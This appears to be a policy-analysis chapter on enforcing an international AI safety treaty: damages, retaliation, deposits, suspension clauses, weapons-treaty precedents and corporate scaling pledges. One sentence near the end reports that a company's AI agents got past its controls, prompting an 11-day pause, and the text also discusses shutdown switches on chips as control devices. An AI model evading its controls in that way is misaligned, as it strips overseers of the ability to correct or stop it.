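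Compensation can work when the disaster is small. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, no government took the Soviet Union to court, and it paid its neighbours nothing. After a permanent loss of control over AI, there might be nobody left to pay or collect. Promising to pay would not make a state more careful either, because it would lose everything in the catastrophe anyway.

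### What a court could award

In 1928 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, ruled on Poland's seizure of a German-run factory at Chorzów. It held that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility follow this standard of full reparation. The wrongdoer must restore what it took, unless the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. It must also pay for losses that restoration does not cover, including lost profits that the claimant can prove. Posner and Sykes (2011) point out in *Efficient Breach of International Law* that reparation compensates and does not punish.

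If the promise was money, the loss is the missing sum plus interest. If the promise was access to AI, a tribunal could measure the loss in at least three ways, which can give very different answers. The first is what the defaulter saved by not delivering. The second is the price of a replacement. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, 10,000 of them would cost roughly $310 million, but that figure means little if export controls prevent anyone from selling the chips to the recipient. The third is what the recipient would have earned with the access. This may be far more than the chips cost, but it is the hardest to prove, because a government would have to show which companies would have started, what they would have sold, and that the lack of chips stopped them.

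Courts can be slow even when the wrong is flagrant. In 1999 the Democratic Republic of Congo sued Uganda over its invasion. Congo won in 2005, but the International Court of Justice did not set the damages until 2022. Congo had claimed more than $11 billion and received $325 million, largely because it could not document most of its losses.

The Court can hear such a case only if both states have consented. When Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting armed rebels, the United States stopped taking part and withdrew its general consent to the Court's jurisdiction. In 1986 the Court held that the United States owed reparation. Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to call for compliance with the judgment, and the United States vetoed the resolution. During the case Nicaragua had put its direct losses at a provisional minimum of about $370 million, but a new government dropped the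 claim in 1991 without collecting anything. China also has a veto, so collecting damages from either of the two leading AI powers would depend on that power's willingness to pay.

### Whether a rich state could buy its way out

A wealthy government might welcome a system of damages, because it could keep its best chips at home and pay compensation instead. Whether a treaty should allow this depends on what kind of right the recipient has. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, classified rights by how the law protects them. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, someone may take it without the holder's agreement by paying a value that a court or other official body sets. The holder of an inalienable right may not sell it, even to a willing buyer. One house can come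 under all three rules. A neighbour must persuade the owner to sell, the government may take the house for a road at an official valuation, and the law will not uphold a sale by an owner who was drunk.

Suppose an advantaged party has promised computing capacity that costs it $200 million a year to supply and is worth $300 million a year to the recipient. A liability rule lets the advantaged party keep the capacity and pay whatever a tribunal thinks it was worth, while a property rule requires it to deliver unless the recipient agrees to take something else.

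In introducing Calabresi and Melamed's article to law students, the International Center for Law & Economics explains that property rules suit cases where a thing is hard to value in advance and bargaining is easy, while liability rules suit cases where the value is clearer and bargaining is difficult. AI access is hard to value, and one donor can bargain with one recipient fairly easily, so a property rule fits. With forty recipients the choice is harder, because any one of them could hold out for an extravagant price.

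Posner and Sykes prefer the liability rule for international law in general. They borrow the idea of efficient breach from contract law, where a party may do better by paying damages than by performing, while the other party is no worse off. If a chip shortage raised the cost of the promised capacity to $500 million, the advantaged party could save $200 million by instead paying the recipient $300 million, the full value of what it lost. They read the rules on reparation as implicitly letting states choose to perform or pay, and they want the payment to equal the harm, with no extra punishment. They cite the trade lawyer Joost Pauwelyn as taking the opposite view, that a state should not be able to acquire another's legal entitlement without its consent.

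Their argument depends on the price being correct. If the recipient can prove only $50 million of its $300 million loss, the advantaged party can pay $50 million to escape a $200 million duty even when there is no shortage. The recipient then has an uncompensated loss of $250 million a year, and the default leaves the two states together worse off.

Damages would also cover only the recipient's loss, even though every state faces the danger if an underpaid recipient loses faith in the bargain and goes back to training large models. Posner and Sykes themselves also note that when one party has made investments it cannot recover, the other can threaten to break the treaty to extract concessions. The exposed party may then need a stronger response than abandoning its own duties. A disadvantaged party that has closed its laboratories before the first instalment arrives is in this position.

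Rich states have kept measures that breached trade rules by accepting retaliation or paying compensation. Europe kept its ban on hormone-treated beef for years while American tariffs penalised its exporters, and then settled by letting in more hormone-free beef. Posner and Sykes think the long breach may have been efficient, because the ban may have benefited European officials more than it harmed foreign ones. In 2010, after Brazil won a case against American cotton subsidies and prepared to retaliate by up to about $830 million that year, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. It kept most of the subsidies, and in 2014 paid another $300 million to end the dispute. Brazil had agreed to the price, which brings the case closer to a property rule. It was able to negotiate that price because it was a large market and could credibly threaten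 retaliation.

Letting a state pay instead of performing is tolerable when it owes money or access that anyone can buy elsewhere, but would be dangerous for the restraint itself. If a rich state could exceed the training limit by paying a fee, the fee would have to cover the chance of a catastrophe that no tribunal could price.

### Withholding what only the defaulter values

A disadvantaged party can put pressure on a defaulter by suspending duties that protect only the defaulter or its companies. For example, nobody's safety depends on whether a factory in Brazil pays royalties to an American drug company. If a treaty let recipients stop enforcing patents held by the defaulter's companies until the promised money arrived, the recipients' own manufacturers would gain, the defaulter's companies would lobby their government to pay, and the training limit would stay in force.

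In an earlier article, *A Typology of Multilateral Treaty Obligations* (2003), Pauwelyn argues that World Trade Organization (WTO) obligations are essentially what Fitzmaurice called reciprocal, so a member can stop performing them towards one other member. This classification also affects whether some WTO members can agree on different rules among themselves in a later treaty. On Pauwelyn's view, an AI treaty could probably authorise its members to withhold patent protection from a party that breaches it. Drafters should still ask the WTO for a waiver, because a trade panel might not accept his view.

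Some benefits are more effective or safer to withhold than others. A small state that raises tariffs mostly makes imports more expensive for its own people, which Posner and Sykes compare to shooting oneself in the foot. They think a threat to withdraw intellectual property protection may be much stronger. Patents are safer to withhold than trade secrets, because a state can resume enforcing a patent but cannot undo the disclosure of a secret. Since companies may hold rights of their own, as the tribunal found in the Mexican tax case, the treaty would have to make clear that they cannot sue over a permitted suspension.

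### Antigua against the United States

The best-known attempt by a small state to use this remedy arose from a dispute over internet gambling. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, began licensing online casinos and betting firms in the 1990s. By 2001 it had 93 of them, employing 1,900 people and making the industry the country's largest employer after tourism, according to *The Antigua-United States*, an article on the dispute published by the US International Trade Commission. Revenue had peaked at $90 million in 1999. Federal laws prohibited taking many such bets from customers in the United States, and in March 2003 Antigua complained to the WTO.

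Antigua and Barbuda argued that the United States had opened its market to foreign gambling services when it joined the WTO's agreement on services. The United States replied that it had never intended to include gambling. In April 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, held that the American commitment did cover gambling. It accepted that the American laws against remote gambling were necessary to protect public morals. But another American statute appeared to allow domestic firms to take remote bets on horse races, and the United States had not shown that it applied the ban equally to foreign firms.

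The United States missed its April 2006 deadline, and a panel confirmed in March 2007 that it had failed to comply. The United States then began to withdraw its commitment on gambling. It settled with the European Union, Japan and Canada by offering better access to other service markets, but it did not settle with Antigua.

In June 2007 Antigua asked for permission to retaliate. It put its loss at $3.4 billion a year, nearly four times its gross domestic product, according to the *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007) that the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) made to the arbitrators. The United States put the loss at no more than $0.5 million. Much of the dispute was about what would have happened if the United States had obeyed the ruling. In the WTO's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* (2007), a majority of the arbitrators assumed that Washington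 would have opened only remote betting on horse races, and one arbitrator disagreed. They set the loss at $21 million a year, which was more than 2% of Antigua's annual output but less than the United States produced in a minute.

WTO members must normally retaliate in the same sector as the violation, and may turn to another agreement only if retaliating there would not be practicable or effective. Intellectual Property Watch's *Antigua To Retaliate Against US By Suspending IP Rights Protection* (2013) explains that Antigua had little in the services sector it could restrict without hurting itself. The arbitrators therefore allowed it to suspend American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year. Antigua obtained formal authorisation in January 2013, almost ten years after its first complaint.

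Antigua is not known to have used this remedy. *Bark But No Bite* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2014) found it still unused in mid-2014. Antigua later told the WTO that it would suspend American copyright by the end of the year if nothing changed, according to infojustice, a website on intellectual property policy. By September 2017 it was asking for negotiations instead. *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO* (New, 2017) reported that the United States owed Antigua some $200 million and had offered about $2 million. In August 2026 the United States was still refusing to pay, according to *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (Wilkinson, 2026).

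The $200 million is about what ten years of unused retaliation add up to, but WTO rules do not turn that into a debt. The award allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year and did not order the United States to pay anything, although infojustice describes it as compensation. After more than twenty years, Antigua had won its case but had not used its right to retaliate, and it had been offered about 1% of what it thought it was owed.

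Several things probably held Antigua back. Its permission to copy American works applied only on its own territory, so other countries could still seize the copies at their borders. To reach $21 million a year at home, every resident would have had to buy more than $200 worth of copied films, music and software. Tourism generated more than half of Antigua's economy, and a third of its tourists came from the United States, so it had much more to lose from a quarrel than Washington did. A group of larger recipients would be better placed, as Brazil was in its cotton dispute, but the states most dependent on promised AI access are more like Antigua.

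The WTO route is now harder to use because the United States has blocked the selection of new Appellate Body members for more than six years. It did so for the hundredth time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). A government that loses a case can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and the ruling against it then has no effect. An AI treaty would therefore need its own panel and a rule letting recipients withhold the listed benefits once the panel finds a default, without a further vote.

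### Deposits, bonds and automatic entitlements

Retaliation still depends on a weak state daring to act and a strong state caring enough to respond. A deposit depends on neither, because the advantaged party hands over something valuable before any dispute starts. Construction clients use a similar device, in which the contractor's bank promises a fixed sum that the client can demand if the work stops. Under many such guarantees, the bank pays before the parties resolve their dispute.

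Suppose the advantaged party in the earlier example promises its computing capacity for three years. It would save $200 million by missing one year and $600 million by missing all three. A panel decides whether each year's capacity arrived, and there is an 80% chance that it will recognise a default. Posner and Sykes explain that when some violations escape notice, the penalty for those that come to light must rise in proportion. For each missed year the deposit must therefore lose

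$200 million ÷ 0.8 = $250 million

or $750 million over three years. An advantaged party that missed one year would save $200 million and could expect to lose 80% of $250 million, which is also $200 million. It would gain nothing, and a slightly larger deposit would make default a clear loss.

The deposit would cost the advantaged party much less than its face value. If the party borrowed the $750 million at 4% and the deposit earned 3%, the net cost would be $7.5 million a year, under 4% of the cost of the capacity. A parliament could approve the money once, before the treaty took effect, so a later parliament could not withhold it by cutting an annual budget.

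For each missed year that the panel recognised, the recipient would receive $250 million, which is $50 million less than the capacity was worth to it. Raising the amount to $300 million would compensate it fully and deter default more strongly. In other cases the defaulter may save more than the recipient loses, and the drafters must then choose between deterring every breach and permitting efficient ones. Brewster (2013), in *Posner and Sykes Book Symposium*, explains that deterring every breach requires removing the defaulter's gain, while permitting efficient breaches requires only paying for the victim's loss. If a treaty's members depend on one another's restraint, its drafters should probably choose deterrence, because a default also weakens the recipient's reasons for staying in the treaty.

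The saving is the least reliable figure in the calculation. A party that breaks a promise to pay money saves the sum it promised. For a party that withholds technology, the saving may include a strategic advantage that no outsider can observe. If the advantaged party secretly valued the lead it kept by withholding the capacity at $1 billion a year, its saving would be $1.2 billion, and the deposit would need to lose $1.5 billion for each missed year. Losing only $250 million a year would then cost the party far less than keeping its promise.

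A smaller deposit can still help if the recipient also uses safe forms of suspension. In the earlier model, defaulting saved the advantaged party 2 units, and the three safe steps together reduced that gain to 1. Paying would become its better choice if defaulting also meant losing a deposit worth slightly more than 1 unit.

The Iran hostage settlement of 1981 is a precedent for a deposit. The United States had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets, and $1 billion of them went into an account in the Netherlands to pay American claimants who won awards against Iran before a tribunal in The Hague. Iran had to replenish the account whenever it fell below $500 million. American companies and individuals collected more than $2.5 billion in all, despite the hostility between the two governments. But Iran let the balance stay below the minimum from late 1992, and in 2000 the tribunal held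 that it was in breach. The original deposit worked better than the promise to replenish it. However, it existed only because the stronger state already held the weaker state's money, and in a two-tier treaty the stronger state would have to make the deposit.

The disadvantaged party therefore has to insist on the deposit before its own restraint takes effect, while it can still refuse that restraint. A due date is not enough if donors face no penalty for missing it. In the draft terms for the ozone fund, UNEP proposed that donors pay their contributions in the year before the money was needed, and that the fund make no commitments until the money arrived. These terms protected the fund from overspending but did not penalize late donors, and the arrears of 1994 show how weak such a duty is.

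The custodian also has to be outside the depositor's reach. A commercial bank that clears dollars through New York would hesitate to defy the US government. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which holds reserves for central banks, would be a stronger choice because treaties protect its assets from seizure. It would pay the recipient when the panel certified a default, and return the balance to the depositor at the end of the term. A recipient that broke the training limit would lose its claim, whereas one paid in full at the start could break the limit and still have the money.

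Automatic entitlements work without a fund. If the members shared a data centre in a neutral country, its operator could transfer some of the defaulter's computing hours to the recipient each month. Or the treaty could lift certain export controls on the recipient after a certified default, so that it could spend the forfeited money on chips. But that provision depends on the defaulter's own customs officers, and if the United States were the defaulter, it could refuse to grant the licences. A defaulter would find it harder to withhold hours on machines that somebody else operates.

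| Remedy | Against a powerful state | Speed | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages from a court | Weak, because it must consent and then choose to pay | Years, sometimes decades | Full for missing money, doubtful for missing access |
| Withheld patents or market access | Depends on the size of the recipient's market | Months if the treaty authorises it in advance | Partial, and costly for a small state that depends on the defaulter |
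| Deposited money or a forfeited bond | Strong, up to the amount deposited | Weeks after a finding of default | Full for missing money, partial for missing access |
| Deposited computing capacity | Strong if the machines are beyond the defaulter's control | Almost immediate | Closest to the original promise, though the machines age |

### When the value lies in having it early

A disadvantaged party could object that money cannot replace a technology whose value lies in having it early. The first companies to use a powerful AI system may win customers, train engineers and set industry standards, and a payment three years later would not restore those opportunities.

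The COVID-19 pandemic gives some support to this objection. COVAX, a scheme to share vaccines between rich and poor countries, had ordered hundreds of millions of doses from the Serum Institute of India. In March 2021, during a severe outbreak at home, India stopped most exports. COVAX had aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach one billion until January 2022. It had money and contracts, but it could not use them to get doses that governments were unwilling to release, and a refund would not have helped anyone who caught the disease in the meantime.

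Access to AI differs from access to vaccines in ways that weaken the objection. Openly published models have trailed the best closed ones by only a few months, so a state that lost access to a particular model could often download a similar one. The treaty would also stop the frontier from advancing, so under an effective limit a two-year-old model might still be close to the best available. Without a treaty, if the length of task that models can complete doubled every four months, that model could complete only tasks 1/64 as long as the newest could. Losing chips would matter more than losing a model, but a recipient could buy replacements if somebody was free to sell them.

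Depositing the computing capacity itself answers more of the objection. Once the machines are running in a neutral country, the advantaged party has already performed and cannot take them back without the recipient's consent. This gives the recipient something like the protection of a property rule without needing a court to enforce it. The machines would need inspection like any others, so that the recipient could not use them to break the training limit after a default. They would also lose value. If the computing power that a dollar buys grew by 30% a year, a fixed number of chips would be worth less than half as much after three years, so the treaty would have to set the deposit in current value and require regular additions.

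Some governments will not accept any amount of compensation. A state that wants AI because its rivals have it, for its defence or its standing, may regard compensation as payment for accepting a permanent disadvantage. Deposits have a different limit, because no one can deposit a technology that does not yet exist. If the advantaged party promised a share of whatever new medicines or safer AI systems it develops over the next decade, forfeiting a bond can penalise it for refusing to share them, but the recipient will still go without.

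## Whether limits on dangerous AI should be open to suspension at all

Even after drawing on a deposit and withholding patent protection, a recipient may not receive what the other side promised. The treaty must either let the recipient suspend the training limit or keep the recipient bound by it. Governments faced a similar choice over poison gas and germ weapons. In 1925 many made their own restraint depend on the enemy's, but by 1993 they had agreed to drop that condition.

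### How weapons treaties dropped the right to reply in kind

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war, though not their manufacture. France ratified it with a reservation, a statement in which a joining state limits what it accepts. The ban would bind France only towards other members, and would no longer apply towards any enemy whose forces or allies broke it. Britain, the Soviet Union and many other states made similar reservations, which turned the ban into a promise not to use these weapons first.

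This arrangement protected states that could retaliate in kind. Germany and Britain held large stocks of gas throughout the Second World War, and neither used it against the other's troops, partly because each feared retaliation. Ethiopia had no gas, and Italy used mustard gas there in 1935 and 1936, defending this as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. A right to resume frontier AI training would similarly benefit governments with chips and laboratories most, because the poorest members of a two-tier treaty would have little to resume.

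The exception for retaliation ended for germ weapons before it ended for gas. In 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological warfare, even in response to a biological attack. He said that such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. A government that retaliated with them would endanger its own people too. The United States also had nuclear weapons, so it gave up little by renouncing germ weapons. When it ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1975, it reserved the right to retaliate with gas but not with biological weapons.

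Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or stockpile these weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has almost the same wording, "never under any circumstances", but it also bans use and allows no reservations to its articles. Before May 1991, the United States had wanted to keep the right to retaliate with gas, along with 2% of its stockpile, until every state able to make chemical weapons had joined. That month President George H. W. Bush gave up both demands, though his government could still answer a gas attack with conventional or nuclear force.

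The Chemical Weapons Convention bars its members from retaliating with chemical weapons, but a member that suffers a chemical attack can ask the others for protective equipment and medical aid. The members can also restrict a violator's rights. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote after investigators found that its air force had used chemical weapons, but the other members were still bound not to use them.

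The record of the biological convention is more mixed. Finke notes in a survey of comparable treaties that the Soviet Union joined it and secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, which Boris Yeltsin later admitted. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 Soviet citizens. No other member openly resumed making biological weapons in response, but this is weak evidence that an unconditional ban survives cheating, because for years the other members only suspected the Soviet Union of cheating.

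Article X of the convention promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses of biology. Many developing countries have also complained for decades that richer members ignore this promise and restrict exports instead. Because the ban applies in any circumstances, these countries cannot lawfully respond by suspending it, and the complaint has never been resolved.

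### Ukraine and the ban on landmines

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997, or Ottawa Convention, uses the same language as the chemical convention. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, and to destroy their stocks. A member may leave on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. The drafters wanted to stop governments from leaving when they were most tempted to use mines.

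Ukraine ratified the Ottawa Convention in 2005. Russia never joined, and it has used mines extensively in Ukraine since its full-scale invasion. According to Dawn, President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 29 June 2025 that he had signed a decree to withdraw Ukraine from the convention because of Russia's mines. *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (Petrenko, 2025) reports that the ministry said the convention had put Ukraine in an unjust position by limiting its ability to defend itself.

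Withdrawing from the Mine Ban Treaty would have had no effect until the war ended. Ukraine's parliament instead passed a law suspending the treaty, and the government notified the United Nations (2025), which keeps the treaty's official record, that the suspension applied from 17 July. The notice cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in general terms. Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that the law relied on Article 62 of that convention, which covers a fundamental change of circumstances.

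Ukraine could not have relied on Article 60, because a state that never joined a treaty cannot breach it. Heorhii Tykhyi, the foreign ministry's spokesman, rejected the idea of reciprocity altogether. According to the Ukrainian news site Livyi Bereh, he said in April 2026 that Ukraine was protecting its people "here and now" and had a right of self-defence under the UN Charter.

Ukraine had a weak case under Article 62 for suspending the Mine Ban Treaty. The article covers only changes that the parties did not foresee and that radically transform their remaining obligations. The treaty's rule on withdrawal during armed conflict shows that its drafters foresaw war. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) called on the other members to challenge the suspension and formally confirm that the treaty does not permit suspension.

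Switzerland's government decided in October 2025 that Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention was incompatible with international law, since the convention does not provide for suspension and allows withdrawal only after a conflict, according to Counter-IED Report's *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine’s suspension of the Ottawa Convention*. Norway, Belgium, Austria, New Zealand and Colombia also lodged formal objections. In December, 77 civil society organisations and five humanitarian groups condemned Ukraine, according to JURIST's *Ukraine condemned for withdrawing from mine ban treaty* (2025). The members' annual meeting that month adopted a report stating that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". It also confirmed that Ukraine still had to comply, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*.

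Researchers for the Landmine Monitor, which tracks the convention, documented that Ukraine had continued to produce and use mines, including 3D-printed ones dropped by drones, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*, an AFP report. The report also describes the first withdrawals in the convention's history, by Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, in 2025 and 2026. None of them was at war, so they could leave lawfully on six months' notice. Norway also borders Russia but stayed, saying that it was important to keep the stigma on mines. Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict.

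Ukraine lays most of its mines on its own territory, where they may maim its farmers and children long after the war. Worldwide, civilians made up 84% of the victims of mines and other explosive remnants in 2025 whose status was known. Suspending the treaty therefore endangered Ukraine's own people, but the government went ahead because it considered the Russian army a greater danger. Ukraine had no lawful excuse, because the treaty applies "under any circumstances". Other governments cited those words to defend the rule, but they did not change what Ukraine did.

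An AI treaty could fail in the same way if one member came to believe that a rival's AI threatened its survival. A late payment is a much weaker reason to take such a risk, so unconditional wording would probably hold better in a dispute over money than in one over a rival's secret training run. Mine clearance can also repair part of the harm in Ukraine, but the harm from losing control of AI may not be repairable even in part.

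### What the draft AI agreements provide

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no article that lets a party suspend its duties because another party has defaulted. It also promises smaller members little that another party could fail to deliver. Members may buy AI chips that outsiders may not, and the preamble mentions access to the benefits of AI, but no article obliges a richer state to deliver money or technology.

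Under the draft, parties respond to a violation by putting pressure on the violator. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can impose extra monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres. Any party may take these actions against a member or a non-member if it has credible evidence that the target is developing superintelligence in breach of the draft's limits, or is about to. Except in emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

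The Council acts by consensus, so either of its two initial members could block a finding against itself. Between those two, the agreement would depend on what each feared the other might do. Smaller states would face penalties they could not impose in return.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets a party withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a phrase taken from arms-control treaties. During those months, the party must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or permanently disable them, under supervision. After it leaves, other states may still use force to stop it from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because other countries might follow one that left to race ahead on AI. They acknowledge that North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons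 despite sanctions. A government that leaves to train large models is unlikely to surrender its chips willingly, so the rule would depend on force, which nobody could safely use against a nuclear power.

The draft does not say that its limits apply in all circumstances, so Article 60 of the Vienna Convention would govern their suspension. A party could then argue that a rival's prohibited training run had radically changed every party's position. The draft requires Protective Actions to be necessary and proportionate and forbids reprisals against those that are, but neither rule excludes this argument.

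Finke instead assumes that the members may be unable to stop an outsider from catching up, and so recommends a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. About 72% of the 86 international agreements in one study had longer notice periods.

Finke would leave out the right to withdraw if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships and which no member could leave for about 14 years, and the disputes over later withdrawals from nuclear treaties. The naval treaty is a doubtful model, though. Finke also reports that several members violated it, and Japan gave notice in time to leave at the earliest permitted date. Members of a treaty with no withdrawal clause could still invoke Article 62, as Ukraine did. Finke thinks a non-member's sudden chance of overtaking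 the members is a likely case for invoking it.

Finke's agreement would also end after five years unless the members extended it. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. A disadvantaged party that had not received its money could refuse to extend the agreement. This would give it some leverage on a fixed date, but it could not resume training before then.

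| Agreement or proposal | Notice for withdrawal | Other conditions on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Extraordinary events, with a statement to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Extraordinary events |
| Mine Ban Convention | 6 months | No effect until any armed conflict ends |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Extraordinary events, and surrender or disabling of chips and chip-making equipment |
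| Finke | 4 months, or no right at all if no outsider could build frontier AI | Extraordinary events |

As the table shows, even the treaties that bind in any circumstances let their members leave. None of the five gives a member an express right to suspend its duties because another member has failed to perform.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty", but uses "conditional" in another sense. The treaty would cover models above a compute threshold. AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, would examine each model during training, with at least some access to its inner workings. If an institute concluded that the risk from loss of control or misuse was unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that the developer paused. Judging by these provisions, the condition is the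 danger of the model.

Conditional suspension loosens a restraint when another state defaults. Scholefield and colleagues' treaty would tighten the restraint when a model looks dangerous, and a missed payment would not affect it. The treaty relies on the institutes to recognise danger, which is a serious weakness. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

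Some proposals contain something close to an unconditional core. Scholefield and colleagues describe one, by Tolga Bilge, that would allow models above 10²³ FLOP only in a joint international laboratory and prohibit all models above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a global moratorium that borrows principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The proposed limits differ by several orders of magnitude, and the proposals concentrate on which models to prohibit.

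### Company pledges that depend on rivals

No government has limited frontier AI on condition that others do the same, but companies have made pledges of this kind. In September 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version broadened the exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, on the ground that Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

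In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

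Over two and a half years, Anthropic's condition for relaxing its pledge widened from an emergency to a competitor's carelessness to ordinary competition. No rival had broken a promise to it. Anthropic wrote the condition, judged whether the facts met it and changed it when the pledge became burdensome. This is limited evidence about states, because a treaty would be harder to loosen when other members have a say. Anthropic's condition also depended on rivals' behaviour, not on money anyone had promised it. But the case suggests that drafters should not let the suspending party interpret the condition alone.

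The argument that one more developer adds little to the risk also holds only under certain conditions. Suppose two developers each run an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The combined chance is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%, so the second developer adds almost as much risk as the first. It adds little only if it is much more careful than the first or if the first is almost certain to cause a catastrophe anyway.

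Companies sometimes stop without asking what their rivals will do, as OpenAI did for 11 days in September 2026 after its agents got past its controls. This fits the view that a developer that recognises a danger to itself needs no promise from others before it stops, although the pause was short and required fairly little sacrifice.

### The case for making the most dangerous limits unconditional

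A suspension clause assumes that a state can stop observing a duty and later resume it, which may be false for a ban on frontier training. A defender of the clause can reply that many disadvantaged parties are years behind, so a short suspension would not bring them near the frontier. This reply is good for states without chips, but weaker for a state that has chips and can download a model a few months behind the best. Drafters could let only the lagging states suspend, but a state's position might change within months, and governments would resent losing the right just as it became valuable.

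One state's suspension may also lead others to suspend. Suppose a lagging state resumes training for a year, adding a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and there is a one in ten chance that a leading power treats this as a reason to resume for three years. At the illustrative hazard of 2% a year, those three years would carry a 5.9% chance of catastrophe. A tenth of that is about 0.6%, six times the risk from the lagging state's own training.

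A breach or a withdrawal might provoke the same reaction, so the suspension clause is not necessarily the cause. A suspension announced in advance, with inspectors still in place, could be less alarming than a secret breach. But the clause makes it lawful to stop complying, so states would probably do so more often. A leading power that wants to resume the restricted work could also cite another state's lawful suspension as a precedent. The United States responded in kind when Russia suspended New START, even though Russia had promised to keep to the treaty's limits, which suggests that hostile governments give little weight to each other's reassurances.

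False alarms are a greater problem if another party's cheating can trigger suspension. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins in South-East Asia, partly on the evidence of yellow spots on leaves. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues later concluded that the spots were the droppings of wild bees. The United States has never withdrawn the accusation. If the Biological Weapons Convention had allowed parties to respond to a violation in kind, the accusation would have given the United States an argument for making germ weapons again.

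To estimate how often this could happen, suppose there is a 1% chance in any year that a rival is secretly breaking the training limit. Suppose also that intelligence agencies notice a real violation 90% of the time and wrongly report one in 5% of the years without one. They would then raise a true alarm in 0.9% of years and a false one in 4.95%, so about 85% of alarms would be false. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be around 40%. The objection applies less to a clause like the ozone treaty's, because a missed payment is much easier to confirm than a secret training run.

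The clause would also reward recklessness. In the earlier model of threats, a government that dismissed the danger, or could pretend to, had the most leverage. It would also have a reason to build data centres before it needed them, much as China built halon plants during the ozone treaty's grace period. The best reply is that a reckless government can threaten to break the treaty anyway, but without the clause it would have to threaten an open breach, for which the other members could penalise it.

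### The case for keeping a right to suspend

Advantaged parties may stop keeping their promises if breaking them has no consequences. The developing countries' complaint about the biological convention is one example, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is another. In 1968 the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the United States and Russia still have thousands of warheads each. Non-nuclear members have repeatedly objected at conferences, but they can do little more without leaving the treaty or breaking it. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory.

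Deposits solve only part of this problem, since nobody can deposit a technology that does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues suggest devices that would give more leverage against withdrawal. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either side shut them down permanently, or new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working.

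Drafters could adapt the second device by giving disadvantaged parties a share in the approvals. If an advantaged party defaulted, the disadvantaged parties could refuse to renew permission for some of its chips. This would put pressure on the defaulting party by reducing the amount of AI in use, whereas responding by resuming training would increase the danger. Rich states would be unlikely to let any one of forty governments switch off software their hospitals use, so the right would have to cover only a fixed share of chips and require the votes of several recipients. Nobody has shown that the locks would work against a determined government. Finke's recommendations assume that no such infrastructure exists.

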